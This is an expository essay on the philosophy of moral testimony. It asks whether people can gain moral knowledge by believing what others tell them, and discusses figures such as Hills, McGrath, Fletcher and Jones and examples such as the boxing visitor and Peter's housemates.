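# Moral testimony: can values be learned by being told them?

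## What moral testimony is, and what optimists and pessimists disagree about

Moral testimony is any statement, offered to a hearer as true, that something is right, wrong, good or bad. An example is telling someone, "You should help others." Moral testimony is one kind of normative testimony, which includes every statement of what people should do or value, even rules of custom and taste. Almost everyone hears moral testimony from early childhood on. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer can come to know a moral truth by believing such a statement and, if she can, whether there is still something wrong with doing so.

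Suppose a neighbour tells Anna that she should help others. Anna might conclude that the neighbour believes this, while thinking the neighbour is mistaken. She might conclude that the statement is true, and so come to believe that she should help others. Or she might conclude only that there may be a reason to help that she has missed, and look for it.

The three are easy to separate. If the neighbour is a hypocrite, Anna will be wrong about his convictions but may still be right about helping. If she looks for a reason and finds one, she no longer needs the neighbour's word. The philosophical dispute is almost entirely about believing the statement because the neighbour made it. Hardly anyone objects to finding out what other people think, or to thinking harder because of what they say.

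### Telling, commanding, advising and arguing

A person can obey a command without forming a moral belief about it. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, describes a soldier who takes prisoners on her general's order, trusting the general's expertise, without forming any view about whether taking them is permissible. Covaci calls this "active deference", but the soldier has not acquired a moral belief, and she could follow such orders for years without learning any moral truths.

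Someone who argues for a moral view wants the hearer to be moved by the reasons for it. Spreading a view by leading the hearer to see why it is right is called propagation, and it differs from asking to be believed. But a hearer who is given reasons may still just take the speaker's word for it. In another of Covaci's examples, two friends, Maria and Jennifer, watch a medical drama in which a doctor overrides a patient's decision. Maria objects that doctors ought to respect the informed choices of autonomous patients, even choices they think mistaken. Jennifer had thought the doctor was right, since the doctor's decision was best for the patient and saved the patient's life. But she knows that Maria is better informed about medical ethics, and she adopts Maria's view because she trusts her, rather than because the reason persuaded her.

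There are two ways to check which of these has happened. Fileva (2022) observes in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that if the speaker later changes her mind, a persuaded hearer need not do the same, because the reasons are now the hearer's own. Covaci adds that if the explanation turns out to be false, a hearer who believed the conclusion because of the explanation will give it up, while a hearer who believed it because of the speaker will keep believing it.

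It is less clear whether taking advice counts as relying on moral testimony. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats taking advice as critically assessing what someone says and then making up one's own mind, which nobody finds objectionable. Other philosophers, including Paulina Sliwa and Eric Wiland, use "advice" for testimony on practical questions, so a person who takes advice may simply be believing what she hears. Covaci suspects that this disagreement is mostly about the word, which seems right. The important question is whether the hearer engages in moral deference, which means believing a moral claim because someone else holds it, not because of reasons she sees herself.

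### Pure and impure deference

Everyone agrees that much moral deference is harmless. Suppose a woman thinks it wrong to cause pain for amusement and wonders whether angling is wrong, but doesn't know whether fish feel pain. A vet tells her that they do, and that angling is therefore wrong, and she believes him. Her deference is impure, meaning that she relies on the vet for a moral conclusion only because he knows a non-moral fact that she doesn't.

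Now suppose she knows everything the vet knows about the nerves of fish and still cannot decide whether causing them that pain is wrong. A friend says it is, and she believes the friend. This is pure moral deference, because she knows all the relevant non-moral facts and defers on the moral question itself. Pessimists are suspicious of this kind of deference.

The wording of a statement doesn't reliably show which kind of deference will follow. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines two people who both accept that if fish feel pain when caught or killed, then eating them is wrong. One of them is an expert on which creatures feel pain. When the expert says only "eating fish is wrong", the other can infer that fish feel pain, and then conclude for herself that eating them is wrong. The testimony is purely moral, but the hearer has used it as evidence about fish. Fletcher calls this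 indirect reliance, and calls reliance direct when the hearer forms her judgement solely on the speaker's word.

Fletcher uses the distinction to question an example of Philip Nickel's. A friend asks the narrator for a loan to cover his rent. The narrator fears that the money would let the friend avoid a crisis in which he might face his addiction to heroin and alcohol. Unable to decide, the narrator asks his own mother, who says he should promise to lend the money once the friend gets his life together. Nickel wanted this case to make readers uneasy about deference. Fletcher finds it easy to feel no unease, since the narrator presumably shares his mother's values and can treat her verdict as evidence of what the loan would do.

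Clean cases of direct reliance need careful construction. In one of Fletcher's cases, a friend says "my cousin did something immoral" and is interrupted, and the listener believes her while knowing nothing about the cousin. The listener relies directly on her word, but also lacks a relevant non-moral fact, which is what the cousin did. (People probably believe remarks like this all the time without a qualm.) Fletcher borrows a cleaner case from Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton. Two people have the same non-moral information about the death penalty. One thinks it over carefully and finds it permissible, or stays undecided, and then judges it impermissible solely because the other says so.

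The line between moral and non-moral information is sometimes blurred. Covaci takes an example from Karen Jones. Even a prediction that an action will upset somebody can be partly evaluative, because calling a person "upset", rather than saying they are throwing a fit, suggests that the distress is not unjustified. Words such as "cruel" and "courageous" mix description and evaluation more openly. Covaci thinks pessimists can accommodate this by allowing degrees, so that deference on a mixed question is more troubling than deference on a factual one but less troubling than pure moral deference. Fletcher sets the problem aside and considers only thin terms like "wrong" and "good".

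### How anyone's word gives knowledge

A true belief can be a lucky guess, so knowledge requires something more, called warrant. When a friend who has looked outside says that it is raining, the hearer seems to get both the friend's belief and its warrant, a process called transmission. Reductionists and non-reductionists about testimony disagree about what the hearer must supply for transmission to happen.

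Reductionists, whose view descends from David Hume's, hold that the hearer needs positive grounds for thinking the testimony reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines the view as also requiring that these grounds not rest ultimately on testimony and that the hearer have no undefeated reason to doubt the speaker. The name reflects the idea that learning from others reduces to perception, memory and inference. The hearer perceives the words, remembers that people have mostly been right, and infers that this is probably right too. Global reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect it, because checking Alice's word means relying on Bill's, and checking Bill's means relying on Carly's. Local reductionists ask only for grounds to trust this speaker on this occasion.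 Their critics reply that a three-year-old has no such grounds and learns from her parents anyway, and that a traveller in a strange country can reasonably believe the first passer-by who tells her where her hotel is.

Non-reductionists, who trace their view to Thomas Reid, hold that we have a right to believe what people say unless there is reason for doubt. Reid thought that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of when not to believe it. Opponents say that this view permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines a group of aliens dropping a notebook in front of a passer-by, who reads in it, apparently in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The passer-by has no particular reason to doubt this, but it would still be irrational to believe it. Elizabeth Fricker has defended a compromise on which adults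 need positive grounds for believing testimony and young children do not. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers on both sides consider testimony an important source of knowledge and argue about how and when it works.

A reductionist will want Anna to have evidence that her neighbour tends to be right about how people should act before she believes him, and it is not obvious where she would get it. If he says he has a new puppy, she can go round and look, but she can't check in that way whether people should help others. A non-reductionist lets Anna believe him straight away unless something counts against him, but then has to say whether the amount of disagreement in ethics does count against him.

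But neither account alone makes anyone a pessimist about moral testimony. Fileva points out that a reductionist still thinks we can believe a reliable witness who says it is raining, whereas many pessimists object to taking even a reliable witness's word on a moral question. Their objection therefore rests on something other than ordinary caution about sources.

### The asymmetry

If a friend says that the taco truck is open, a hungry person can believe her and go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is far less clear that he can believe solely on her say-so that eating the truck's carne asada is morally wrong. Fileva compares two cases in which everyone is able to work out the answer. A diner who could calculate the tip may let a companion do it just for convenience and accept the result. But if he lets the companion answer a moral question for the same reason, people expect him at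 least to have tried to answer it himself first.

The asymmetry is this difference in how acceptable deference seems on moral and on non-moral matters. Optimists hold that relying on moral testimony is not, as such, worse than relying on other testimony, so they have to explain why it seems worse. Pessimists hold that relying on moral testimony has a problem that relying on other testimony doesn't, and they have to say what the problem is. Fletcher says only that moral deference "seems" more problematic, which is compatible with both views.

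McGrath argued in 2011 that the asymmetry between moral and non-moral testimony is awkward for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which people may know or fail to know. If there are such facts, we would expect some people to know more of them than others, and deferring to those people should be as ordinary as deferring to a chemist. A crude relativist can easily explain the asymmetry, because if moral truth differs from person to person, another person's verdict is no guide to what is true for you. Hills thinks this advantage is small, because anti-realists with more sophisticated theories also talk of moral truth and moral knowledge, so they too must explain why one person cannot pass that knowledge to another.

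Contrasting moral testimony with other testimony may not be quite the right way to frame the puzzle. Taking someone's word that a painting is beautiful also strikes many people as odd, and Fletcher finds some deference about what is good for oneself odd too. Hills therefore drops the contrast and asks how it can be unacceptable to trust moral testimony when one could gain knowledge that way. The puzzle rests on three assumptions: that there is moral knowledge, that trusting testimony can provide it, and that gaining it is always acceptable. A pessimist needs to deny only one of them.

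### Unavailable or unusable

In 2007, Robert Hopkins distinguished two kinds of pessimism. On the unavailability view, moral testimony never makes moral knowledge available to the hearer. On the unusability view, it may well do so, but some further norm makes it unacceptable for her to use that knowledge. Hopkins thought the unusability view was the stronger form of pessimism, and he took the norm to be that one must grasp the moral reasons for oneself.

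The idea of knowledge that one may not use has everyday parallels, though it sounds peculiar. Fileva describes a referee who is competent to judge a manuscript but learns that a second referee is more competent. Adopting the second referee's verdict would probably make the first referee's report more accurate, but it would defeat the purpose of asking her.

Fletcher finds it natural to call unavailability the epistemic complaint and unusability the moral one, but notes that Hopkins himself rejects this description. Hills, for one, thinks that a hearer who declines to defer can have a respectable epistemic aim, which is moral understanding. Someone with moral understanding grasps why something is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge similar cases.

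An optimist therefore has two separate jobs. Against the unavailability view, she has to show that nothing about moral questions stops knowledge from passing between people. Even if she succeeds, an unusability pessimist will agree with her and still object to deference. To answer that pessimist, the optimist has to argue that the norm against deference does not exist, or that it applies equally to testimony about chemistry and train times. This second argument does not answer someone who thinks that no knowledge was passed on in the first place.

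Hills gives a reason to think the unusability view is closer to what bothers people. Doubts about who is reliable on moral questions, and about how much people disagree, apply to one's own judgement as much as to anyone else's. They could be a reason to suspend belief, but they cannot easily explain the thought that people should work out moral questions for themselves.

Pessimists also differ over how strong their claim is. The strongest version says that a mature, unimpaired adult should never defer on a purely moral question, and a single convincing exception would refute it. Few pessimists need a claim that strong. *Moral testimony pessimism* (Crisp 2014) defends the view that relying on others' moral testimony is "morally or epistemically regrettable", but treats this as a pro tanto reason, one that has some weight but can be outweighed. Fileva presumes that moral deference is "guilty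 until proven innocent", a presumption that is sometimes overcome. An optimist and a moderate pessimist could agree in case after case about whether to defer and still disagree about whether deferring was at all regrettable. The line between the two labels is also unclear. Errol Lord calls himself an optimist because he sees no obligation not to defer, although he thinks something is amiss when people do.

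### Where the question came from

Much of the unease about moral testimony is older than the debate. Immanuel Kant held that the moral law must be "self-given", and Fileva, citing Linda Zagzebski, traces the present worry to Enlightenment ideals of moral agency. In *Moral Testimony*, Curtis cites Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) for the view that people should seek moral advice without accepting others' judgements wholesale. Bernard Williams, who was not a Kantian, found the idea of simply deferring to an ethical expert ridiculous.

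For a long time philosophers had little theory of testimony to set beside these ideals. Coady, whose *Testimony* (1992) did much to revive the subject, blamed the neglect on an individualist streak in the theory of knowledge. Once philosophers had accepted that people know a great deal by taking others' word for it, exempting morality began to seem to need a defence. In "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999), Jones argued for trusting some moral testimony, using the example of a man who was bad at recognising sexism. Nickel countered in 2001 that morality requires understanding as well as correct belief. Hills developed the point in 2009 with the case of Eleanor, who stops thinking about whether eating meat is wrong and asks a friend instead. Sliwa's "In Defense of Moral Testimony" followed in 2012.

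Philosophers still disagree about whether unease about pure moral deference is justified. In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, a talk announced for August 2026 at the Australian National University, McGrath (2026) supposes that any source of non-moral knowledge can also be a source of moral knowledge, and asks what then explains the unease. Sliwa attributes it to badly chosen cases, such as characters who do not know that killing the innocent is wrong, or questions so controversial that nobody could identify a reliable speaker. Timothy Williamson, writing in 2025, dismisses it as a parochial cultural preference for autonomy. McGrath thinks the unease is justified because pure deference leaves a person unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

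## A stranger says boxing is wrong: does knowledge pass from speaker to hearer?

A man on holiday has tickets to a boxing match but isn't sure where the stadium is. On the way he bumps into a friend, who tells him it is on 21st Street. He takes her to be reliable and heads there. She then asks what he is going to see, and when he says boxing, she tells him that watching boxing is morally wrong. He takes her to be reliable about this too, and goes back to his hotel.

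Fletcher opens with this story because something seems wrong when the visitor believes the speaker's moral claim, but not when he believes her directions. The speaker is a friend, but she could be a stranger if the visitor had equally good reason to trust her. The story raises several worries. One that can be considered separately is whether the visitor now knows that watching boxing is wrong in the way that he knows where the stadium is.

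The visitor can't know that watching boxing is wrong unless it is wrong. If it is permissible, he has formed a false belief, just as he would have if the stadium were on 12th Street. He must also be relying on his friend for the moral claim itself. If he defers because he thinks she has read something about brain injuries that he hasn't, his deference is impure, and nobody objects to that. So we will assume that watching boxing is wrong, that the friend knows this, and that the visitor knows as much as she does about what happens to boxers.

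### The No Difference Thesis

On these assumptions, McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, would see no special obstacle to his knowing both things. Her No Difference Thesis holds that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they transmit warrant. She defends it against what Hopkins called the unavailability view, mainly by arguing that every major current account of testimony, reductionist or non-reductionist, supports it.

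A reductionist asks what grounds the visitor has for trusting his friend. For the directions, he might have noticed that she knows the city and has never sent him the wrong way. For the moral claim, he might have noticed that she thinks carefully about moral questions, that she doesn't bend her principles to suit herself, and that he has usually come to agree with her answers after working through the questions himself. If he has grounds like these and no undefeated reason for doubt, he has warrant. These conditions are the same for any subject, so if he has no such grounds, he lacks warrant for the moral claim, just as he would lack it for the directions if he had no grounds for trusting her about the city.

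A non-reductionist holds that the visitor may believe what he hears unless something counts against it, so even a complete stranger could give him knowledge. He would lose his right to believe her directions if she were obviously drunk or a second passer-by pointed the other way. Similarly, he would lose his right to believe her moral claim if she turned out to be selling tickets to a rival event, or if people he had equal reason to trust told him the opposite. A non-reductionist who wanted to exclude moral claims would have to add a special condition for them and justify it.

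McShane claims only that this makes a good prima facie case. A pessimist could reply that philosophers developed these accounts by thinking about stadiums and train times, and never asked whether they fit ethics. That is a fair point, but the pessimist still has to explain what about a moral claim stops warrant from passing. McShane considers five attempts to undermine the thesis and argues that they all fail.

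### Looking for a difference

Disagreement is a reason for caution about any contested question, moral or not, so it doesn't set moral testimony apart. Many thoughtful people enjoy boxing and see nothing wrong with it. On either account of testimony, this may count against believing the friend, and perhaps it even stops the visitor from knowing that she is right. But disagreement among historians can undermine a historian's word in the same way, and some moral claims are hardly disputed at all, such as the claim that it is wrong to punch a stranger for fun.

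Michael Cholbi has argued that nobody can identify moral experts. If he is right, a reductionist will think that hearers seldom have warrant for moral beliefs they take from others. This would be a serious practical problem, but it wouldn't show that a hearer who had found a reliable speaker would fail to learn from her.

A lack of first-hand acquaintance can't fully explain why deferring to someone else's moral judgment seems odd. Many philosophers think a person must see a painting before he can judge it beautiful. Fletcher is willing to extend this requirement of acquaintance to morality, since it is hard to judge an action wrong without knowing what the action is. But the visitor knows what boxing is, and Fletcher notes that deferring about a painting seems at least as odd when the hearer has seen it and formed a different opinion.

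The broader suggestion that no claim about what is correct or what people should do can pass from one person to another seems too strong. Someone can learn from Ruth that the Spanish word "soñoliento" means sleepy, or that Hilary knows a lot about economics, and Fletcher points out that claims about meaning and knowledge are arguably normative. Hyun (2017), in *Essays on Moral Realism*, gives two more examples. A man dressing for a dinner party asks his wife whether a brown jacket would be unfashionable with the rest of his clothes, and another man, writing a work email, asks a friend whether it would be impolite to use the recipient's first name. Both know all the relevant non-normative facts and simply accept the answer, and neither seems to have done anything strange. A pessimist can still say that fashion and etiquette, unlike morality, are matters of convention, but must then explain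 why testimony is a problem for morality in particular.

Another possibility is that the visitor lacks warrant because he doesn't know what makes watching boxing wrong. Lee, Robson and Sinclair mention this objection in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, though they note that philosophers more often treat the lack of understanding as a moral or practical fault than as a lack of warrant. The objection would also rule out much ordinary knowledge. The visitor can know that the stadium is on 21st Street without knowing why the city built it there, and people know that aspirin relieves headaches without knowing how. Understanding may still matter a great deal in ethics for other reasons.

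The hardest evidence to dismiss is how the visitor would sound if he repeated what he had learned. Suppose the friend's name is Ruth. "It's on 21st Street. Ruth told me" is a good answer to a question about the stadium. "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke, or like a roundabout way of reporting Ruth's opinion. If the visitor knows that watching boxing is wrong, it is puzzling that he can't cite Ruth when he says so. Fletcher concedes that there are several possible explanations. Listeners may expect anyone who calls something wrong to say what is wrong with it, and so find the answer unhelpful for a reason unrelated to knowledge. (He suggests testing this by having the listener ask "How do you know?" before Ruth's name comes up.) Or they may trust people more about streets than about ethics. Fletcher thinks the remark sounds odd because it is difficult to form moral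 feelings on someone's say-so. Since any of these could explain the oddness, it doesn't show that the visitor lacks knowledge.

None of these differences gives much support to the unavailability view. Julia Driver wrote in 2015 that philosophers had reached a consensus that testimony can transmit moral knowledge. One could still resist the No Difference Thesis more radically, by denying that the friend has any moral knowledge to pass on.

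### If there is nothing to know

Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements are more like desires or feelings than like beliefs about the world. In A. J. Ayer's early version, called emotivism, a person who says that watching boxing is wrong is expressing a feeling about it, and a feeling is neither true nor false. If so, the friend can tell the visitor something true about 21st Street but nothing true about whether boxing is wrong. Hopkins pointed out that if there is no moral knowledge, no one can transmit it, and if testimony requires knowledge to transmit, there is no moral testimony.

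This might also explain why deference seems odd. In Hyun's reconstruction, people defer to get true judgements, so deferring is pointless where no judgement can be true, and people feel uneasy because they recognise this, perhaps only implicitly.

Hyun objects that impure deference would then be equally pointless and ought to make people equally uneasy. In one of his cases, someone who knows little of the history wants to know which Nazi officials committed the worst atrocities, and accepts the verdict of a friend who has studied it and shares his moral outlook. In another, a man who has had too much to drink offends a friend with an insensitive joke and asks the designated driver whether he ought to apologise. In a third, four-year-old Cynthia tries to steal her little sister's favourite toy, and believes her father when he tells her that stealing is wrong. Hardly anyone finds these cases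 troubling. Hyun classes all three as impure because he also uses the word for hearers whose judgement is impaired or still developing.

A non-cognitivist can explain some of these cases. There are truths about what the Nazi officials did, and the friend's verdict is evidence of them. The drunk man may be treating the driver's answer as a prediction of how he will feel about the joke when he is sober, which can be true or false. Cynthia's case is much harder to explain. She lacks no fact about the toy, and she may not yet have any settled attitude to stealing for her father to predict. A non-cognitivist could say that her father is shaping her attitudes instead of informing her, but would then have to explain why it is fine to shape someone's attitudes this way when she is four and odd when she is forty. The reason can't be that there is no moral truth, since on this view there was none when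 she was four either.

Ordinary moral argument is also a problem for simple non-cognitivism. David Brink pointed out in 1989 that people usually put moral claims forward as assertions, argue as if there were right answers, deliberate when they are unsure, and believe they could be mistaken. The visitor and his friend might argue about whether the boxers' consent makes a match acceptable, each convinced that the other had got something wrong. Emotivists have to explain why people behave this way if there is nothing to be right about. And if asking the friend is futile because no answer is true, thinking it through alone should be futile too, yet people who are uneasy about deference usually recommend it.

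Most non-cognitivists today avoid these difficulties by allowing that moral claims can be true. Simon Blackburn, for example, takes a minimalist view of truth, on which judging that a claim is true amounts to no more than judging as the claim does. Anyone who thinks that stealing is wrong can then also say that it is true that stealing is wrong. Fletcher notes that denying moral knowledge is now far from the norm among non-cognitivists, and he regards it as a significant cost of the "no-knowledge" explanation that only those who deny it can use it. Those who accept it still owe the explanation that Hills asked for, of why the friend couldn't pass her knowledge on. (Fletcher's explanation from feeling is still open to them, because it doesn't involve denying moral knowledge.)

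### McGrath's puzzle for realism

Even if non-cognitivism doesn't explain the unease very well, the unease may still be a problem for its main rival, moral realism. McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), developed the argument. In outline:

1. If moral realism is true, pure moral deference should be no more problematic than deference on other matters.
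2. Pure moral deference seems more problematic than deference on many other matters.
3. So there is some reason to doubt moral realism.

The first premise rests on the idea that, if realism is true, some people will know the moral facts better than others. McGrath wanted to show how hard the puzzle is, and did not claim to have refuted realism. She thought one reply was the most promising, and Fletcher reports that she tentatively accepted the explanation that deference leaves people without moral understanding.

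A realist might first question how much the second premise shows, since it is only about how deference seems, and McGrath allows that the strangeness may be only apparent. She suggested in 2009 that this attitude might be common only in the relatively secular, post-Enlightenment West. Hyun discussed the matter with philosophers and non-philosophers for five years and reports that many of them don't share it. These are impressions, not survey results, but they make it risky to base a theory of the nature of morality on the feeling.

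The first premise is also less secure than it looks. Realism gives us reason to expect that people can learn moral facts from one another, but it doesn't imply that there is nothing morally wrong with learning them that way. There is a fact about what a friend thinks, and reading her diary is an excellent way to learn it, but that doesn't make it all right to read it. So if people are uneasy about moral testimony because they feel that adults ought to work out moral questions for themselves, their unease is no evidence against realism. The puzzle arises only if they are uneasy because they sense that moral knowledge can't be passed on, and the previous arguments give little reason to think that it can't.

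Hyun adds that the puzzle counts against realism only if some anti-realist theory explains the unease better. Besides non-cognitivism, McGrath suggested two candidates. The first is simple subjectivism, on which calling something wrong means saying that you disapprove of it. Deferring to someone about whether boxing is wrong would then be like asking them what you disapprove of, which would be odd. But Hyun imagines that you overhear Jake say that eating meat is wrong, ask Jill whether what he said is true, and simply accept her answer. If subjectivism is right, you have deferred to Jill about Jake's attitudes, which is not odd. Yet deferring to her in this case seems just as odd as asking her directly whether eating meat is wrong.

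McGrath's other candidate explanation is constructivism, the view that moral truth depends on what would emerge from a specified process of deliberation. A constructivist might say that deferring is a mistake because it treats moral truths as if they already existed and only had to be reported. But if any truths are constructed, truths about fashion are, and the man with the brown jacket did nothing odd in taking his wife's word for one.

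Hyun also argues more generally against anti-realist explanations of unease about moral deference. Either everyone who feels this unease accepts some anti-realist theory on which moral deference is flawed, or some of them don't. If they all do, a realist can explain their unease by their belief in the theory, even if the theory is false. If some don't, the theory can't explain their unease, because they don't recognise the flaw, just as sourness doesn't put someone off drinking milk he has no idea has gone sour.

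The second half of this argument is too quick. People often react to features they couldn't describe. A native speaker, for example, can wince at an ungrammatical sentence without knowing the rule it breaks. If moral judgements were feelings, a convinced realist might find it strange to adopt one on request, whatever her theory. The sour milk has no effect on someone who hasn't opened the carton, but people form moral judgements all the time and may well have some sense of how they do it.

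Realists have also tried to explain why moral deference arouses suspicion. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* (Davia and Palmira 2015) suggests that it does so for the same reason as deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed than oneself to judge the matter. If this is right, moral testimony is not special, and the visitor could still learn from someone who really did know better. But a realist who accepts this has to explain why people are so much more evenly matched in ethics than in physics. Hyun thinks the unease probably has several causes and proposes two: moral deference is unfair, and it is bad for a society in which most adults work out moral questions for themselves.

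Hyun admits that the puzzle could weaken the case for realism even if it doesn't favour any rival theory. Brink's observations about moral argument are meant to support realism by showing that it fits the way people conduct moral inquiry. If people avoid asking someone who knows, which is a perfectly good method of inquiry, then realism fits their practice a little less well than Brink supposed. This problem is much smaller than the original one, and a realist who can explain the unease in moral terms avoids it.

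### Gillian and the e-readers

Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, argue that optimism is the more natural view of moral testimony. They argue against a strong pessimist, who thinks that there are moral truths and identifiable moral experts, but that the experts' word gives the rest of us no reason to believe anything. They define an expert as someone whose moral beliefs are each significantly more likely to be true than a non-expert's.

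In one example, Gillian, a first mate on Hawaiian pleasure cruises, runs aground on an island whose inhabitants are at war with one another and with all visitors. She meets one of them, who may or may not mean her harm. She can escape with little risk, but only if she shoots him with the ship's harpoon gun. She has no time to work out whether this would be right, and she expects to face more such choices. She can take one of three devices on board. Two are e-readers that scan what she believes about her situation and flash a moral expert's view of it onto her glasses. The third turns out to be a container for a pill that would speed up her own moral reasoning, so that she would immediately reach the conclusions she would otherwise reach after long reflection.

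Pessimists should presumably tell Gillian to take the pill, since it improves her reasoning without making her defer to anyone. But she knows that she will make more moral mistakes with the pill than with an expert e-reader, and that other people may die as a result. Reisner and Van Weelden find it plausible that it is wrong to knowingly make yourself more likely to do wrong. Gillian may lose something of value by deferring, but to show that she shouldn't defer, a pessimist has to show that this loss matters more than having true beliefs and not harming people. It is easy to find some reason against deference but hard to find one strong enough to settle what anyone should do, which Reisner and Van Weelden call the "pro tanto problem".

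They also think pessimists are committed to a controversial view about reasons for belief. According to evidentialism, the only reasons for believing something are evidence that it is true. An expert's word is evidence, so an evidentialist should say that Gillian has a reason to believe it. A pessimist who admits that there are moral truths and experts therefore has to appeal to reasons other than evidence.

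Some non-evidential reasons for belief are fairly harmless. Suppose Larry's doctor tells him that he will recover from an illness if and only if he believes that he will. Larry has a practical reason to believe it, and the belief will be true if he has it. The pessimist, however, needs practical or moral reasons against believing what the evidence supports. Reisner and Van Weelden reject evidentialism themselves and don't deny that such reasons exist, but they object that pessimists rely on them, usually without noticing how large a commitment this is.

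Gillian's story favors the optimist in one respect, because she knows which devices contain the views of experts, and hardly anyone in real life knows such a thing. She also faces an emergency, while the visitor with the boxing tickets has all evening to think, and nobody will die if he gets it wrong. Still, the story makes it very hard to believe that a reliable person's word on a moral question counts for nothing. It does not refute Crisp's moderate pessimism, a weaker view that Reisner and Van Weelden consider plausible but uninteresting, and on which they take no position.

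### Taking someone's word and doubting one's own

So far the visitor has had no opinion about boxing. Suppose instead he has thought about it and decided that watching is fine because the boxers consent. His friend knows the same facts, has thought about them as carefully, and says watching is wrong. He might take her word for it and believe that watching is wrong. Or he might just wonder whether he has made a mistake, and stop being sure.

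Lee and colleagues distinguish two roles that testimony can play. In its first-order role, it is the basis for a new judgement. In its higher-order role, it bears on whether the hearer responded properly to evidence she already had. In their example, two history professors, Able and Mable, have read the same books and attended the same seminars. Able concludes that Richard III killed the princes in the Tower, and Mable concludes that he didn't. When Able tells her his view, Mable learns nothing new about the fifteenth century, but she may have reason to suspect that she misjudged the evidence. Finding out that she was biased or drugged could give her the same kind of reason.

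Ignoring such reasons would sometimes be absurd. Lee and colleagues imagine a diner who quickly calculates her share of the bill as £17.88, then learns that the other nine diners, all as good at arithmetic as she is, got £17.99. She should at least become less confident in her answer.

Most arguments for pessimism do not apply to the higher-order role. Pessimists commonly object that a person who takes a moral belief from someone else doesn't understand why it is true, or lacks the feelings that should go with it. But if the visitor moves from thinking that boxing is fine to having no opinion, he hasn't acquired a new moral belief, so this objection doesn't apply. One can therefore consistently hold that he should never come to believe that boxing is wrong just because his friend says so, but that he should sometimes become less sure that it is fine. Lee and colleagues think that arguments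 from autonomy have the best chance of ruling out both roles, though not in a straightforward way. They also tentatively conclude that moral testimony doesn't give people reason to doubt themselves in quite the same circumstances as other testimony does, which counts somewhat against this middle position.

The distinction makes the original story harder to interpret. The visitor who goes back to his hotel may believe that watching boxing is wrong, or he may only have become unsure and decided that a match isn't worth the risk. He could know that watching is wrong only if he believes it.

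It also creates a difficulty for anyone who accepts the higher-order role but holds the unavailability view. Suppose the visitor was 80 per cent confident that watching boxing is fine, and after hearing his friend he is 60 per cent confident. His confidence that it is wrong has then risen from 20 per cent to 40. If several more friends, equally careful and thinking independently, agree with her, it might reach 90. A pessimist can insist that he should stop at having no opinion and not conclude that watching boxing is wrong. But the pessimist cannot easily defend this by saying that his friends' word is no evidence that it is wrong, having already counted their word as evidence against his view that it is fine.

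## Peter and his housemates: how to tell whom to believe on a moral question

Even if people can learn moral truths from one another, a hearer still has to work out whom to believe. In "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge", Karen Jones gave the example of Peter, who had lived for two years in a cooperative house. Existing members had to approve any newcomer unanimously, and several times some of them vetoed a male applicant because they thought he was sexist. Peter was firmly committed to opposing sexism and racism, but he was bad at noticing them. He could recognise flagrant cases, and sometimes a subtler one once someone explained it, but he didn't seem able to apply what he had learned to the next subtle case.

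The women in the house would tell Peter that an applicant was sexist, and often he couldn't see why. As Wiland (1999) retells the story in a review of Jones's paper, Peter felt that he had to be able to endorse the group's decisions, and that it would be irresponsible just to trust the others' judgement. He came to believe that the threat of a veto was making the decisions unjust, and he moved out.

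### Why Jones thinks he should have believed them

Jones holds that Peter should have been willing to take the women's word. He knew that he missed subtle sexism. If he also had good reason to think that the women were better at spotting it, then his own failure to see anything wrong with an applicant was very weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

Peter's refusal left him mistakenly believing that his housemates were deciding unjustly. It may also have made it harder for him to improve. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, suggests that Peter is more likely to understand why the men were sexist if he first accepts that they were.

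The refusal looks like a moral failure too, even though Peter was trying to be conscientious. If he opposes only the sexism he can see for himself, he will oppose only the flagrant kind. He also wronged the women by treating their sound judgements as injustices. Chamberlain, citing later work by Wiland, says we might well think that someone who rejected such testimony was unjust, disrespectful or self-centred. The refusal harmed the group as well, because Peter resented every veto he couldn't understand. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that refusing even limited deference, combined with too much trust in oneself, makes it harder for people to deliberate together.

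Wiland doubted that Peter would have been taking anyone's word on a moral question. Perhaps the women told him only that an applicant treated women differently from men, which is a non-moral fact, and he judged this wrong by his own principles. Jones had anticipated this objection. She said that sexism is *morally unjustified* differentiation on the basis of sex, so calling a man sexist already includes a moral verdict. Wiland answered that Peter could presume any such differentiation is unjustified until he learns otherwise. But Jones pointed out in *Reply to Wiland* (1999) that almost all our norms for dealing with one another depend on gender. If Peter presumed that every difference in treatment was wrong, he would have to condemn nearly everybody.

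Suppose an applicant asks the men about the rent and the women about the cooking, and Peter hears every word. If one of the women tells him that this was sexist and not just clumsy, she isn't reporting anything he missed. In practice he would probably have missed a few facts, such as how often the applicant interrupted, so his deference would be partly impure, but his deference on the moral question would still need explaining.

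Wiland also objects that believing the women needn't have changed what Peter did, because he could have agreed with them about the applicants and still preferred a house that decided by majority. Wiland thinks moral trust is mostly a matter of taking advice. In his version of the story, Peter has moved to a house with majority voting and can't decide about a candidate. A member he trusts says that the candidate seemed a bit sexist, though she isn't certain, and that it would be wisest to pass him over. Peter votes no, trusting her about what to do and not only about what to believe.

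Jones replied that her Peter left because he wanted no part in unjust decisions, so he would have stayed if he had believed the women. She regards advice as a kind of testimony with a narrower use. An adviser usually has to know a lot about Peter's other values to tell him what he should do, all things considered, so advice is mainly for people who are close. But someone he barely knows can tell him that an applicant is sexist, provided he has good grounds for trusting her.

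### The credentials problem

It isn't obvious how Peter could get those grounds. Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. People who are good at answering hard moral questions don't need to consult an expert, and people who aren't can't tell whether a supposed expert's answers are correct. The problem would remain even if moral experts were common.

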